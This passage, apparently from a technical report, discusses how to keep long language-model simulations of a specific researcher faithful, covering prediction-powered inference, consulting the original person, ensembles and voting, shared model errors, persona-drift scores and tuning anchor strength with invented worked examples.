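Prediction-powered inference averages a model's predictions over many cases, then corrects that average using a smaller set of cases for which human answers are also available. Suppose a simulated researcher judges 1,000 plans and rejects 20 per cent. The real researcher judges 50 of those plans and rejects 30, whereas the simulation rejected only 10 of the same 50. The simulation's rejection rate on those 50 plans is 40 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 60 per cent.

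The correction removes bias, but the predictions make the estimate more precise only if they track individual answers. The largest possible reduction in variance is

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and human answers, n is the number of human answers and N is the number of additional predictions. With n = 50, N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.3, the original's 50 answers are worth about 55. With ρ = 0.7 they are worth about 94.

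In the 12 behavioural experiments, the highest correlation was 0.26, which would reduce the number of participants needed by at most 6.7 per cent. In that experiment the twins also predicted an effect in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the twins could make up for recruiting only 90 per cent of each study's planned participants, which would require a correlation above √0.1, or about 0.32. At the studies' real sizes, the twins failed to do so in all 500 simulations of each experiment.

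A second test used a survey of 1,056 American partisans about how each party thinks the other sees it, where knowing someone's party should make their answers much easier to predict. GPT-5.4's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.22 with people's answers, and the largest reduction in variance for any of the six models was 6.9 per cent. Human answers did correct the models' overall bias. With 500 of them, GPT-4.1-mini's average error against the survey's results fell from 46.6 points to 3.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that human answers can correct a prediction's bias but can't create information about individuals that the prediction lacks.

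The same limit would apply to consultation. A few dozen answers from the researcher can show that the simulation approves too many plans, and by roughly how much, but not which of the plans the researcher didn't review it should have rejected. The correlation between the simulation's answers and the person's may be higher for a researcher, since it is calculated across questions instead of people and any competent model can tell some good plans from bad ones, but builders would have to measure it. The 12 experiments tested only one published set of twins, so a better design might perform better.

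### No trial with a real researcher

No published trial appears to have paused a long simulation to consult the researcher being simulated, then measured whether the simulation's later judgments improved. The closest case is the replica of Daniel Dennett, in which Dennett answered the same ten questions as the model, but his answers were used to test the model and nothing was corrected from them.

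Other simulations of scholars rely on published work. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) extracted the reasoning of two heritage studies scholars from their publications and used it to instruct a language model. Three senior academics assessed the simulations' peer review, supervision and lecturing, and rated both simulations at or above the level of an Australian senior lecturer. In two debates, one of ten rounds and one of fifteen with the speaking order reversed, each simulation kept the same commitments. These results concern the quality and consistency of the work, and the scholars themselves might still have written different reviews.

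Consultation also needs the living person's cooperation, which many such projects lack. Authors 39 (2026), a platform of "AI researcher twins" built from public papers, states that the researchers have not endorsed their twins and that the answers do not reflect the researchers' current views.

In a small first trial, builders could start three copies from the same saved state at step 40. One would receive the original's answers to eight questions, the second, as a placebo, would receive a colleague's answers to the same questions, and the third would receive nothing. After 40 more steps, all three would answer the same held-out questions. Detecting a gain of 0.06 in A would again take roughly 470 questions and several runs.

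The held-out questions should include some that the original's stated reasons apply to and some that they don't. If the simulation improves only on the first group, it has learned those reasons. If it improves on both, that suggests the original's answers restored something more general.

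## Running the simulation several times and combining the results

The person being simulated has limited time for builders to consult them, but running the simulation several times and combining the results takes none of that time. Like re-insertion, this adds no information about the person. It can cancel out errors that vary from run to run, but not an error that every run makes.

### Keeping the runs independent

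Two runs are independent if a mistake in one gives no clue about whether the other has made the same mistake. Runs of the same simulation are never fully independent, but builders can make them more so.

Each run needs its own context from the first step, because copies forked from a saved state at step 60 all have the same drift from those 60 steps. The runs also must not share notes, because if one misreads a paper and puts its summary in a common file, the error spreads to the others.

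Builders can also give each run different material. If the core packet contains ten verdicts, each run could get a different seven in a different order, along with a different selection of the relevant passages, though each run then has a little less information about the person. Using different base models varies the runs more, but steering settings don't carry over between models, and a weaker model may do worse research.

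Small variations between runs may not make their errors much more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five open-weight models judge which of two answers was better, using two prompt styles each. They expected judges with the same prompt style to share more errors, but on their main dataset prompt style made no difference. Pairs of judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

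### Ways to combine the results

After 100 steps, ten runs will have read different papers and written different drafts, which can't be averaged. Builders therefore need to ask every run the same question, such as whether to approve a particular plan, and combine the answers. If they then give the combined answer to all the runs, the runs will share any error in it from then on.

For a choice between fixed options, users can take a vote across the runs. For ratings, they can take the mean or the median. Suppose five runs rate a plan 6, 7, 7, 6 and 1 out of 10. The mean is 5.4 and the median is 6. The median is better if the fifth run misread the plan. But if the real person has an unusual objection to the plan, the fifth run may be the only faithful one, and both a vote and a median would discard it.

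Runs can also give probabilities, which can then be combined. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared ways of combining 15 models' forecasts on prediction-market questions. A formula that weighted each model, using weights learned from 160 past questions, did better than the mean, the median and each individual model. Builders with several base models could learn such weights from the person's past answers, if they keep those questions out of the final test.

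Another option is to choose the run closest to the corpus. If builders measure closeness by text similarity, they will probably pick the run that best imitates the person's writing style. Choosing the run that scores best on held-out questions is safer, but the top score may be partly luck. If ten runs each match the person's answers half the time, the best of them will score about 55% on 200 questions by chance alone. Builders should therefore test the chosen run again on new questions.

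Finally, a model can merge the runs' arguments into one report. This suits objections, because one run that finds a fatal flaw may be worth more than nine that approve, and somebody can check whether the flaw is real. Merging verdicts is riskier. Suppose the original approves a plan only if its method is sound and its cost is reasonable:

| | Method sound? | Cost reasonable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
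| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | Reject |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Reject |

A merged report that took the majority view on each point would list no faults in the plan but still recommend rejecting it. Builders should keep each run's verdict with its reasons.

### The limit on averaging

Suppose the original would rate a plan x, and run *i* rates it

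x<sub>i</sub> = x + b + e<sub>i</sub>

Here b is the bias, an error in the same direction in every run, and e<sub>i</sub> is the rest of the run's error, which averages zero. Let s² be the variance of e<sub>i</sub> and r the correlation between the errors of any two runs. The variance of the average of n runs adds n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by n²:

(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²)/n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

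Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Only the last part shrinks as n grows. With b = 0.5, s = 1 and r = 0.4, the error falls like this:

| Runs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 0.65 |

Going from one run to three removes two thirds of the error that averaging can remove. After ten runs, halving the bias would lower the error to 0.52 and halving the correlation would lower it to 0.53, while ninety more runs would lower it only to 0.66.

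Averaging n runs with pairwise correlation r gives the same variance as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent runs. With r = 0.4, ten runs are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than 2.5.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested averaging directly in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They had the model o4-mini answer every question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 320 times, and averaged n answers at a time, for n up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n and the bias didn't change. Their analysis treats each question separately, so an error that the runs share on one question counts as bias. In the formula above, a shared error counts towards r instead if its direction changes from question to question. Averaging doesn't remove the error under either definition.

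Sometimes repeated runs vary too little for combining them to help. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that repeated calls to the same model gave such similar scores that combining three, five or seven of them brought no meaningful gain.

### When voting lowers fidelity

The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as independent voters are added, provided that each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the result worse.

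Suppose that each run gives the original's answer to a question with probability 0.45, and otherwise the generic answer that a competent researcher would give. In a vote of eleven, the original's answer needs at least six votes, which happens with probability

Σ<sub>k=6</sub><sup>11</sup> C(11, k) · 0.45<sup>k</sup> · 0.55<sup>11−k</sup> ≈ 0.37

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of eleven. Repeating the whole vote shows what happens to consistency:

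| Runs in each vote | Chance that the original's answer wins | Chance that two separate votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 101 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Each increase in ensemble size moved the simulation further from the original person, but builders who checked only whether their votes were repeatable would think larger ensembles were better.

A simulation with an average fidelity of 0.45 won't match the original with that probability on every question, though. Suppose it gives the original's answer with probability 0.8 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. A vote among eleven copies then raises the average from 0.45 to just 0.49, because it brings the probability close to 1 on the first half and close to 0 on the second. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, as the number of votes from one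 model grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. Builders should estimate this share before adopting a vote, by asking several copies each held-out question.

The same paper notes that the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. If 40 per cent of runs give the original person's answer and three other answers get 20 per cent each, a large vote would choose the original's. This probably doesn't help much when simulating a person, because the simulation's wrong answers tend to be the same generic one.

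### Errors that different models share

Running the simulation on different base models would help if the models made different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong in a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

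The newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested have the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time when choosing between two answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. The three frontier models from different companies still did better without the others, at 93.3 per cent.

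A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which. Similarly, the real researcher's answer may be among a simulation's runs, but its builders could identify it only by asking the researcher or finding the answer in the corpus.

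These studies all used questions with right answers. The shared mistakes could be larger when simulating a person, because every run uses the same core packet, with the same gaps.

### Whether drifting runs scatter or converge

If runs drift in different directions, averaging them removes much of the drift. If they drift towards the same place, r and b both grow as the runs continue, so averaging helps least late in the runs, when the builders most need to correct the drift.

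*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* offers the closest evidence. The researchers had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They represented the content and style of every reply as a list of 384 numbers and tracked how the lists changed. Conversations by different models began close together and then separated, and each model's conversations ended in their own region. The researchers call these regions attractors, after the states that physical systems settle into.

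For each of eight models, the distance to the nearest other model's region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of the model's own conversation endings. When selected conversations were repeated with three different random seeds, they returned to similar regions. Removing the instructions to argue for or against a topic didn't change the pattern, and without them each model settled at its own level of support for the topics instead of at a neutral one.

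This suggests that copies of one model converge, and that different models may drift in different directions. Fictional characters' questionnaire answers also moved towards the default assistant's, which would make every copy drift towards the same answers. But the debates lasted only 20 turns and didn't simulate particular people, and a list of numbers that mixes content with style can't show whether the copies reached the same verdicts.

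When the researchers paired different models in the debates, the models' final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each model debated itself. The effect ranged from 68 per cent closer for one pair to slightly further apart for another. Their opinions did not always converge. One model assigned to oppose a topic became more supportive, while another kept its assigned position throughout. Letting simulated researchers debate before they vote would therefore make their votes less independent, and the most influential model might simply be the one that is hardest to persuade.

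Other evidence suggests that long runs scatter. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance rather than bias, on both science questions and programming tasks. If the same is true of simulated people, ensembles would be more useful in long runs than in short ones. Copies could become more alike in manner even as their results on hard problems vary more. In Dongre and colleagues' equilibrium model, a run fluctuates around a stable level of drift, so averaging would remove the fluctuation but not the drift.

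Builders can test this on their own simulation by starting ten runs, forking each at steps 0, 50 and 100, and asking the copies the same held-out questions. If A(t) falls while the runs increasingly agree with each other, they are converging on something other than the original. If A(t) and their agreement both fall, the runs are scattering, and a vote may recover some of the loss.

### Ensembles of simulated individuals

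No published study seems to have combined several long runs of one simulated person and compared the result with that person's judgments. Two studies of survey answers suggest how much such a test could find.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, using each person's attributes and values to predict their answers to 15 attitude questions. The simulated answers correlated with the real person's answers at 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. They correlated more strongly, at 0.59 and 0.55, with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile. Real people's answers correlated with that average at only 0.44, so the simulated answers followed the profile average more closely than the real answers did.

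They also generated answers several times for the same persona. The variation from run to run was only 12 per cent of the variation among real people that the profile couldn't explain. An ensemble of these simulations would mostly repeat what is typical of the profile. The profiles contained much less information than a researcher's corpus does, so runs of a better-informed simulation could behave differently.

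Richer descriptions didn't solve the problem in the second study. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Using repeated answers from the Twin-2K-500 survey, they estimated that 61 per cent of the variance in deviations was stable, and that nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions, such as liking jazz but not cilantro. The simulation recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent.

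Ahn and colleagues found that other prompts, other models and a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, still left most of this part unrecovered. Builders would use much the same changes to make an ensemble more varied. Fine-tuning one model on people's earlier answers made its predictions more varied but less accurate about individuals. The spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, while the question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variance in deviations to 1.7.

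One encouraging result came from the data with repeated answers, where the simulation recovered 13.4 points of question-specific signal on ten questions about which policies people supported, but only 0.4 on 29 others. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the personal records contained more relevant information about policies or the model used that information better. A researcher's corpus might give a similar advantage on subjects it covers.

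As with the other anchors, builders need a control, which here is an ensemble of the bare model. If voting raises the bare model's agreement with the person as much as it raises the simulation's, it has improved general reasoning rather than the likeness.

### Disagreement as a reason to ask

Running the simulation several times is more useful for deciding when to consult the real person than for producing the final answer, because when the runs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong about that person.

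Some evidence suggests that answers are less reliable when repeated runs disagree. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), models answered each of 200 questions ten times under various invented personas. Agreement among the ten answers had a correlation of 0.53 with accuracy, compared with 0.10 for the models' stated confidence. Asking a simulated researcher how sure it is would therefore be a poor substitute for running it several times.

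The closest test with real people used a different signal, the probability the model gave its chosen answer. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built digital twins of 88 crowd workers and let each twin answer a survey question only if that probability was above 75 per cent. The person answered the rest. The twins answered 51 per cent of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. Their error across all questions was 1.22, which implies about 1.48 on those left to the person. The method left the harder questions to the person, but the twins were still almost a point off on the ones they answered.

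Agreement between runs is only a weak sign that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, with 50 answers to each question in each test. The correlations between agreement and accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest version gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time on 77 per cent of its GPQA entries, and its majority answer was wrong on 48 per cent of those. These models are now old, but a smaller check on Claude models found the same overconfidence.

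### Mistakes that no run reveals

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer, an error that no measure of agreement can detect.

Five runs each judge 100 decisions. On 25 of these, each run gives the original's answer with probability 0.5. On some others the runs share a mistake and give the original's answer with probability only 0.05. On the rest, the probability is 0.95. The builders take to the original every decision on which the runs split three to two:

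| | 5 shared mistakes | 25 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the majority gets wrong | 18 | 38 |
| Decisions that split three to two | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong verdicts the original corrects among those | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong verdicts they would correct in 17 random decisions | 3 | 6 |

Asking about split decisions corrects more than twice as many errors as asking at random when the runs share few mistakes, but hardly more when they share many. In both cases, the split decisions include fewer than one shared mistake on average. Only the randomly chosen questions in each consultation can show how many shared mistakes there are.

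Builders can also look for cases where the runs agree too easily. If all five runs approve a plan, but the bare model also approves it and the search finds nothing close in the corpus, the agreement is weak evidence of what the original would decide. Some of the questions at the next consultation should be about such decisions.

The choice of models depends on what the ensemble is for. *LLMs as a Jury* reports that repeated runs of one model can show more clearly when to doubt an answer, while a mixture of equally accurate models with less correlated errors gives better answers. Repeated runs of one model may therefore be enough to choose which questions to ask the person being simulated, though they share more mistakes than different models would.

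### What an ensemble costs

A single run of 100 steps in the running example processes 5.25 million tokens. Builders could repeat the whole run, fork copies at the ten most important decisions, or start fresh copies at those decisions that see only the core packet and a 10,000-token plan. The forked copies in this example branch off after every tenth step:

| What the builders add | Extra tokens | What the copies share |
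|---|---|---|
| Four more complete runs | 21 million | The model and the core packet |
| Five forked copies at each decision | 2.9 million | The same, plus everything in the run so far |
| Five fresh copies at each decision | 0.65 million | The same model, packet and plan |

Copies forked from the main run take little compute but inherit its drift, so they may all repeat a mistake made at step 20. Fresh copies avoid that drift and take even less compute, but they lack the information gathered during the run. If they disagree with the main run, the cause could be drift or new evidence, and the person being simulated would have to decide which.

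Builders can reduce computing further by starting with three copies and adding two only if they disagree. On a decision where each copy gives the same answer 95 per cent of the time, this takes an average of 3.3 copies instead of five. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a study that cut computing by a factor of up to 7.9 in this way, with almost no loss of accuracy. Because the method stops when the first copies agree, it does not catch mistakes they share.

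To estimate how often the runs disagree in general, builders have to divide a limited number of calls between asking more questions and repeating each question more times. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) recommends making both numbers roughly proportional to the square root of the total number of calls, so 400 calls could cover 20 questions asked 20 times each.

Hägele and colleagues point out that ensembling is impractical when a model acts in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. For example, ten copies of a simulated researcher can all read the same paper, but they can't each send its author a different reply. Builders should therefore combine the copies' verdicts before the simulation takes any step it can't undo.

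## Setting the strength of the anchors without rewarding mimicry

Builders must choose the strength of each anchor: how often to re-insert the core packet or consult the original, how many passages to retrieve, how large a steering coefficient to use, and how many runs to combine. If they take the obvious approach and increase the strength until a score stops improving, the result depends on which score they use. In the earlier voting example, tuning for repeatability would have led them to choose the worse ensemble.

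### What raises each consistency score

Work on persona drift commonly uses five kinds of score, and a simulation can do well on all of them without sharing the original's judgment:

| Score | What it compares | What can raise it without better judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | The simulation's answer now and its own first answer | Repeating the first answer, or being vague every time |
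| Agreement with the persona text | Each line and the description of the person | Restating the description, or avoiding anything it could contradict |
| Agreement between lines | Each line and the earlier ones | Repetition, or never committing to anything |
| Style similarity | The simulation's wording and the original's | Copying favourite phrases |
| A judge model's rating | An excerpt and a list of traits | Displaying the listed traits more obviously |

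Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use embedding distance. Before a conversation starts, they ask a simulated character what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it at this stage of life. They ask again at set points, in a separate call that leaves the conversation untouched. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, as in retrieval, and the score is

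Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(a<sub>0</sub>), E(a<sub>t</sub>))

where a<sub>0</sub> is the first answer, a<sub>t</sub> is the answer at turn *t*, and E gives an answer's list of numbers. Identical answers score 0, and the highest possible score is 2.

Luo and Laban justify the score by assuming that embeddings change little when a model says the same thing in other words. But the score also has to rise when the model reverses its opinion, and embeddings often place a sentence close to its negation. Suppose a simulated researcher first says, "I would turn this plan down, because one model size shows nothing," and later says, "I would approve this plan, because one model size shows enough." The distance between these answers could easily be smaller than the distance between the first answer and "No, the result may vanish at another scale", which gives the same verdict in different words.

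Luo and Laban used the score to test a change in how two models see their shared conversation. Chat software normally labels text as coming from a user or an assistant, which can confuse a model about which lines are its own. They instead labelled the history from each model's own point of view. This lowered drift by between 0.006 and 0.042, depending on the model and the question, though one of the nine reductions was not statistically reliable. Human annotators separately checked whether one speaker had started to take on the other's role. They found this in 9 to 82 per cent of the conversations with ordinary labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new ones. This is strong evidence that the new labels help models keep their roles, but it is hard to say what a fall of 0.03 in embedding distance means for a character's opinions.

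Embedding scores also depend on the other speaker. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini played invented characters. When its partner was another GPT-4o-mini, the conversation in the collection most similar to a given one came from the same character 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when the partner was DeepSeek-V3.2. Builders comparing two anchor strengths for a simulated researcher should therefore give both runs the same papers and correspondents.

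Asking a simulation about itself can also fail to reveal that its persona is fading. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested seven models with three prompt designs and found that their descriptions of themselves stayed stable, while personas of high and moderate intensity became less visible in what they wrote over long conversations. Held-out questions could mislead in the same way. A simulated researcher might reject a weak plan when a test asks for its verdict but let a similar plan through during a day's work. To reduce this risk, builders can place some held-out plans in a forked copy's ordinary queue, with the same instructions as the rest.

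### Training on a consistency score

Reinforcement learning gives a model's outputs a numerical reward and makes highly rewarded kinds of output more likely. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, uses consistency as the reward to improve simulated patients, students and chat partners. Without this training, models playing depressed patients tended to act as if they had recovered after a few turns. Earlier work had found that a simulated student was easily persuaded to adopt a learning style that was simpler to teach.

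Their judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the dialogues three scores. Persona agreement is the share of a character's lines that do not contradict its description, and line agreement is the share that do not contradict any of its earlier lines. For the quiz score, the judge wrote five multiple-choice questions about the description, which the simulation answered during the conversation with the description still in its prompt.

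Persona agreement and line agreement can differ widely. When Gemma-2-2B played students, it scored 0.51 on persona agreement and 0.93 on line agreement, so it often contradicted its description but rarely contradicted itself.

Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded only persona agreement when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They report that this cut inconsistency by over 55 per cent and raised persona agreement by 58.5 per cent in open conversation, 37.6 per cent in therapy and 20.6 per cent in teaching. If the untrained model had the scores from their earlier comparison, the trained one reached about 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99.

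The paper's personas were invented, so there were no real people to compare the trained model with. Human annotators rated whether excerpts of dialogue were consistent. According to the paper's tables, pairs of annotators agreed 73 per cent of the time, and the judge agreed with annotators 80 per cent of the time. (The text gives 69 and 77 per cent.) This supports using the judge to detect contradictions, though people don't agree very well about what counts as one.

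The paper's sample dialogues, which include the judge's comments, show how the reward can miss errors. In one, a character who was supposed to be a sustainability coordinator from Wisconsin introduced himself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest. The judge marked that line and the next as contradictions, but it passed the following three, in which he kept talking about the invented job, because it evaluated each line without the rest of the conversation. He therefore scored 0.6 despite describing his life wrongly throughout.

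A social work student scored a perfect 1.0. Her description covers her studies, her volunteering with undocumented immigrants and her love of poetry, but in all five of her lines she says, in slightly different words, that food brings people together.

The judge, whose verdicts supplied the reward, also made obvious mistakes. It was supposed to answer yes if a line contradicted the description. In one teaching dialogue, it explained three times that the student's question fitted the description but then answered yes, so the student scored 0.4 instead of 1.0. In another, it wrote that several lines contradicted the description, but the dialogue still scored 1.0.

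A simulated researcher could score perfectly by replying to every plan with the same sentence from its core packet, such as "I care most about what result would make you give up." That sentence can't contradict the packet or an earlier copy of itself, and its style is the original's own. If it was also the first answer, the embedding distance is zero. The researcher would still not have given an opinion on any of the plans. Training or tuning on these scores need not lead to anything so extreme, but they don't penalize it.

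The method doesn't require this reward. Builders could instead reward agreement with the original person's recorded verdicts, but they could then no longer use those verdicts for testing. A few hundred verdicts are also very little to train on, so the model might memorise them.

### A correction written from the test

Leins and colleagues slowed drift in their simulated students far more with a targeted correction than with any other insertion.

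The monitor model that wrote each correction received the judges' ratings and a target for each of the 18 symptoms that formed the experiment's outcome. If the student showed too little of a symptom, the monitor had to write an instruction that would bring it out naturally in the current situation.

The monitor's insertions depended on the ratings, so a higher score afterwards does not show how much more like the persona the student has become. Suppose the rating for restlessness has fallen and the monitor tells the student to mention fidgeting. The student does so, and the judges raise the score. The student may have become more like the persona in general, or may only have mentioned fidgeting. The other insertions did not have this advantage, because their text was fixed in advance.

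A separate problem is that the target came from the judges' ratings at turn 4 of the same conversation. Starting scores for the same model and persona varied between conversations, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Two conversations could therefore easily start 8.6 points apart, with one a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below. The monitor would try to hold each at its own starting level, and a change of about 4.3 points within either conversation counted as drift and triggered a correction. The correct level in one conversation would therefore have counted as drift in the other.

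The researchers acknowledge that "stability is not validity" and that their method may preserve an inaccurate first impression. They also point out that the same four models played the students and judged them. The judges' average ratings had a statistical reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but models can agree with each other and still rate differently from people.

A partial fix would be to show the monitor only nine of the symptoms and measure the outcome on the other nine. If the simulation stayed as faithful on the hidden symptoms as on the visible ones, the correction would have restored more than the symptoms it named. People who know students with ADHD could also judge the conversations without knowing which had been corrected.

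The same mistake could spoil A(t), the share of held-out questions on which a simulated researcher matches the original. If a monitor learns that the simulation approved plan 14 and the original rejected it, the monitor can write an instruction to reject plans like 14, and A(t) will rise on that set of questions. Builders should keep three sets of the original's judgments: one for writing corrections, one for choosing the strength of the anchors, and one held back until the final test.

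### When the simulation should change

People learn during a long piece of work, so a simulation that never changes is also wrong. Abdulhai and colleagues say that their training treats identity as fixed and may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) adds that a real trait can depend on the situation and need not show throughout a conversation. A student with ADHD might sound distracted when describing a lecture and calm when talking about a friend, and a correction that kept the symptoms constant would remove that difference.

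Held-out answers from before the run can't reveal an anchor that makes the simulation ignore new evidence. Builders also need questions that the original person answers after reading the same papers as the simulation, and they should separate the answers that changed from those that didn't.

In an invented case, there are 60 such questions, the original changes 20 answers, and two simulations matched all 60 at the start:

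| | Simulation with a strong anchor | Simulation with a weak anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Matches where the original's answer stayed the same | 38 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Matches where the original's answer changed | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All matches | 40 of 60 | 42 of 60 |

The totals are almost equal, but the simulations need opposite treatment. The strongly anchored one ignores evidence that convinced the original person, while the weakly anchored one follows the evidence fairly well but drops opinions that the person kept.

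A researcher's standards usually change more slowly than their verdicts. Someone may demand tests on three sizes of model for years while changing their mind about which methods pass. This suggests anchoring the simulation firmly to the standards, for instance by inserting them often, and inserting the verdicts less often, always with their dates and reasons. The simulation could then reach new verdicts using the person's old standards.

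As discussed with the retest ceiling, a simulation can reasonably be steadier than the person in other respects. But if it agrees with its own first answers more often than that ceiling, the extra consistency isn't evidence that it resembles the person.

### Checking the judge before tuning

Multiple-choice questions need no judge, because a program can compare the answers. If the simulation writes its verdicts in free text, a judge has to decide whether they match the original person's, and a model is the cheapest option.

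Judge models make errors that can favour one setting over another. After Luo and Laban changed how they labelled the conversations, their judge model still reported role confusion in 3 to 24 per cent of them, depending on the pair of models, although human annotators found none. With ordinary labels, 97 per cent of the judge's reports of confusion were correct, but it missed about 14 per cent of the cases that people had marked.

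Before relying on a score, builders can test it on planted answers. For each of perhaps 30 questions, they write three answers: the person's verdict in new words, the opposite verdict in the person's own phrases, and a competent generic answer that commits to nothing. If the second answer scores higher than the first, the score rewards mimicry, and if the third does, it rewards vagueness. Asking a judge whether two verdicts agree is also safer than asking whether one contradicts the other, because the judge in the teaching dialogue seems to have mixed up what "yes" meant.

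Using judges from at least two companies, none of which made the simulation's model, gives some protection against a shared preference. If the best anchor strength changes with the judge, the person being simulated or a close colleague should compare a sample of the verdicts by hand.

### A worked example

To choose a strength, builders run the simulation at several settings, from no anchor to one that is clearly too strong, and plot fidelity, A, and surface consistency, C, for each. Both scores are sums of simpler parts:

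A(t) = r + g

C(t) = r + w

Let r be the share of questions on which the simulation repeats a first answer that matched the original, w the share on which it repeats a first answer that did not match, and g the share on which it gives a new answer that matches. In the first invented example, r was 0.45, w was 0.30 and g was 0.05, so A was 0.50 and C was 0.75. An anchor that makes the simulation repeat itself can raise both r and w, but only the rise in r improves fidelity.

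The next figures are also invented. The builders re-insert the 3,000-token packet at different intervals during a 100-step run and ask 200 held-out questions at the end. They repeat every setting with a placebo anchor, a text of the same form about restaurant reviews. At step 0, A is 0.62.

| Packet inserted | Right answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated | New right answers | A | C | A with placebo |
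|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | – |
| Every 20 steps | 102 | 62 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Every 10 steps | 110 | 64 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Every 5 steps | 112 | 70 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Every 2 steps | 113 | 75 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

C rises all the way down the table, so a builder who looked only at consistency would insert the packet every two steps. But A stops rising once the packet is inserted every ten steps. With the packet inserted every two steps instead of every ten, the simulation repeats 14 more of its first answers, but 11 of them are wrong. It also loses 5 right answers that it had reached during the run, so it ends up with two fewer matches in total.

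The builders should therefore insert the packet every ten steps, because beyond that point C still rises but A does not. The placebo shows that the interruption accounts for 0.02 of the 0.08 gain at this setting, and the person's material accounts for the other 0.06.

Real curves will be noisier than this. The difference in A between inserting every 20 steps and every 10 is only six questions, or 0.03. If 16 questions switched between matching and not matching, the standard error of that difference is about 0.02, so the difference is weak evidence for the more frequent setting. A sensible rule, which statisticians use to choose between models, is to take the weakest setting within one standard error of the best. Here that is still every 10 steps, though only narrowly. Several runs at each setting would reduce the noise that comes from variation between runs.

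Testing five settings and four placebos with three runs each takes 27 runs, or about 142 million tokens at 5.25 million per run. Asking 200 questions in forked copies at step 100 adds at least 20 million tokens per run before any discount for repeated text, so the questions take much more computing than the runs themselves. Builders can avoid most of this by first trying only three settings (none, every 10 steps and every 2 steps) and adding others where A seems to change direction.

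The chosen setting may have done best partly by luck, so the builders compare it with using no anchor on the questions reserved for the final test. Detecting a gain of 0.08 takes about 260 questions if the same share of them switch as in the earlier examples.

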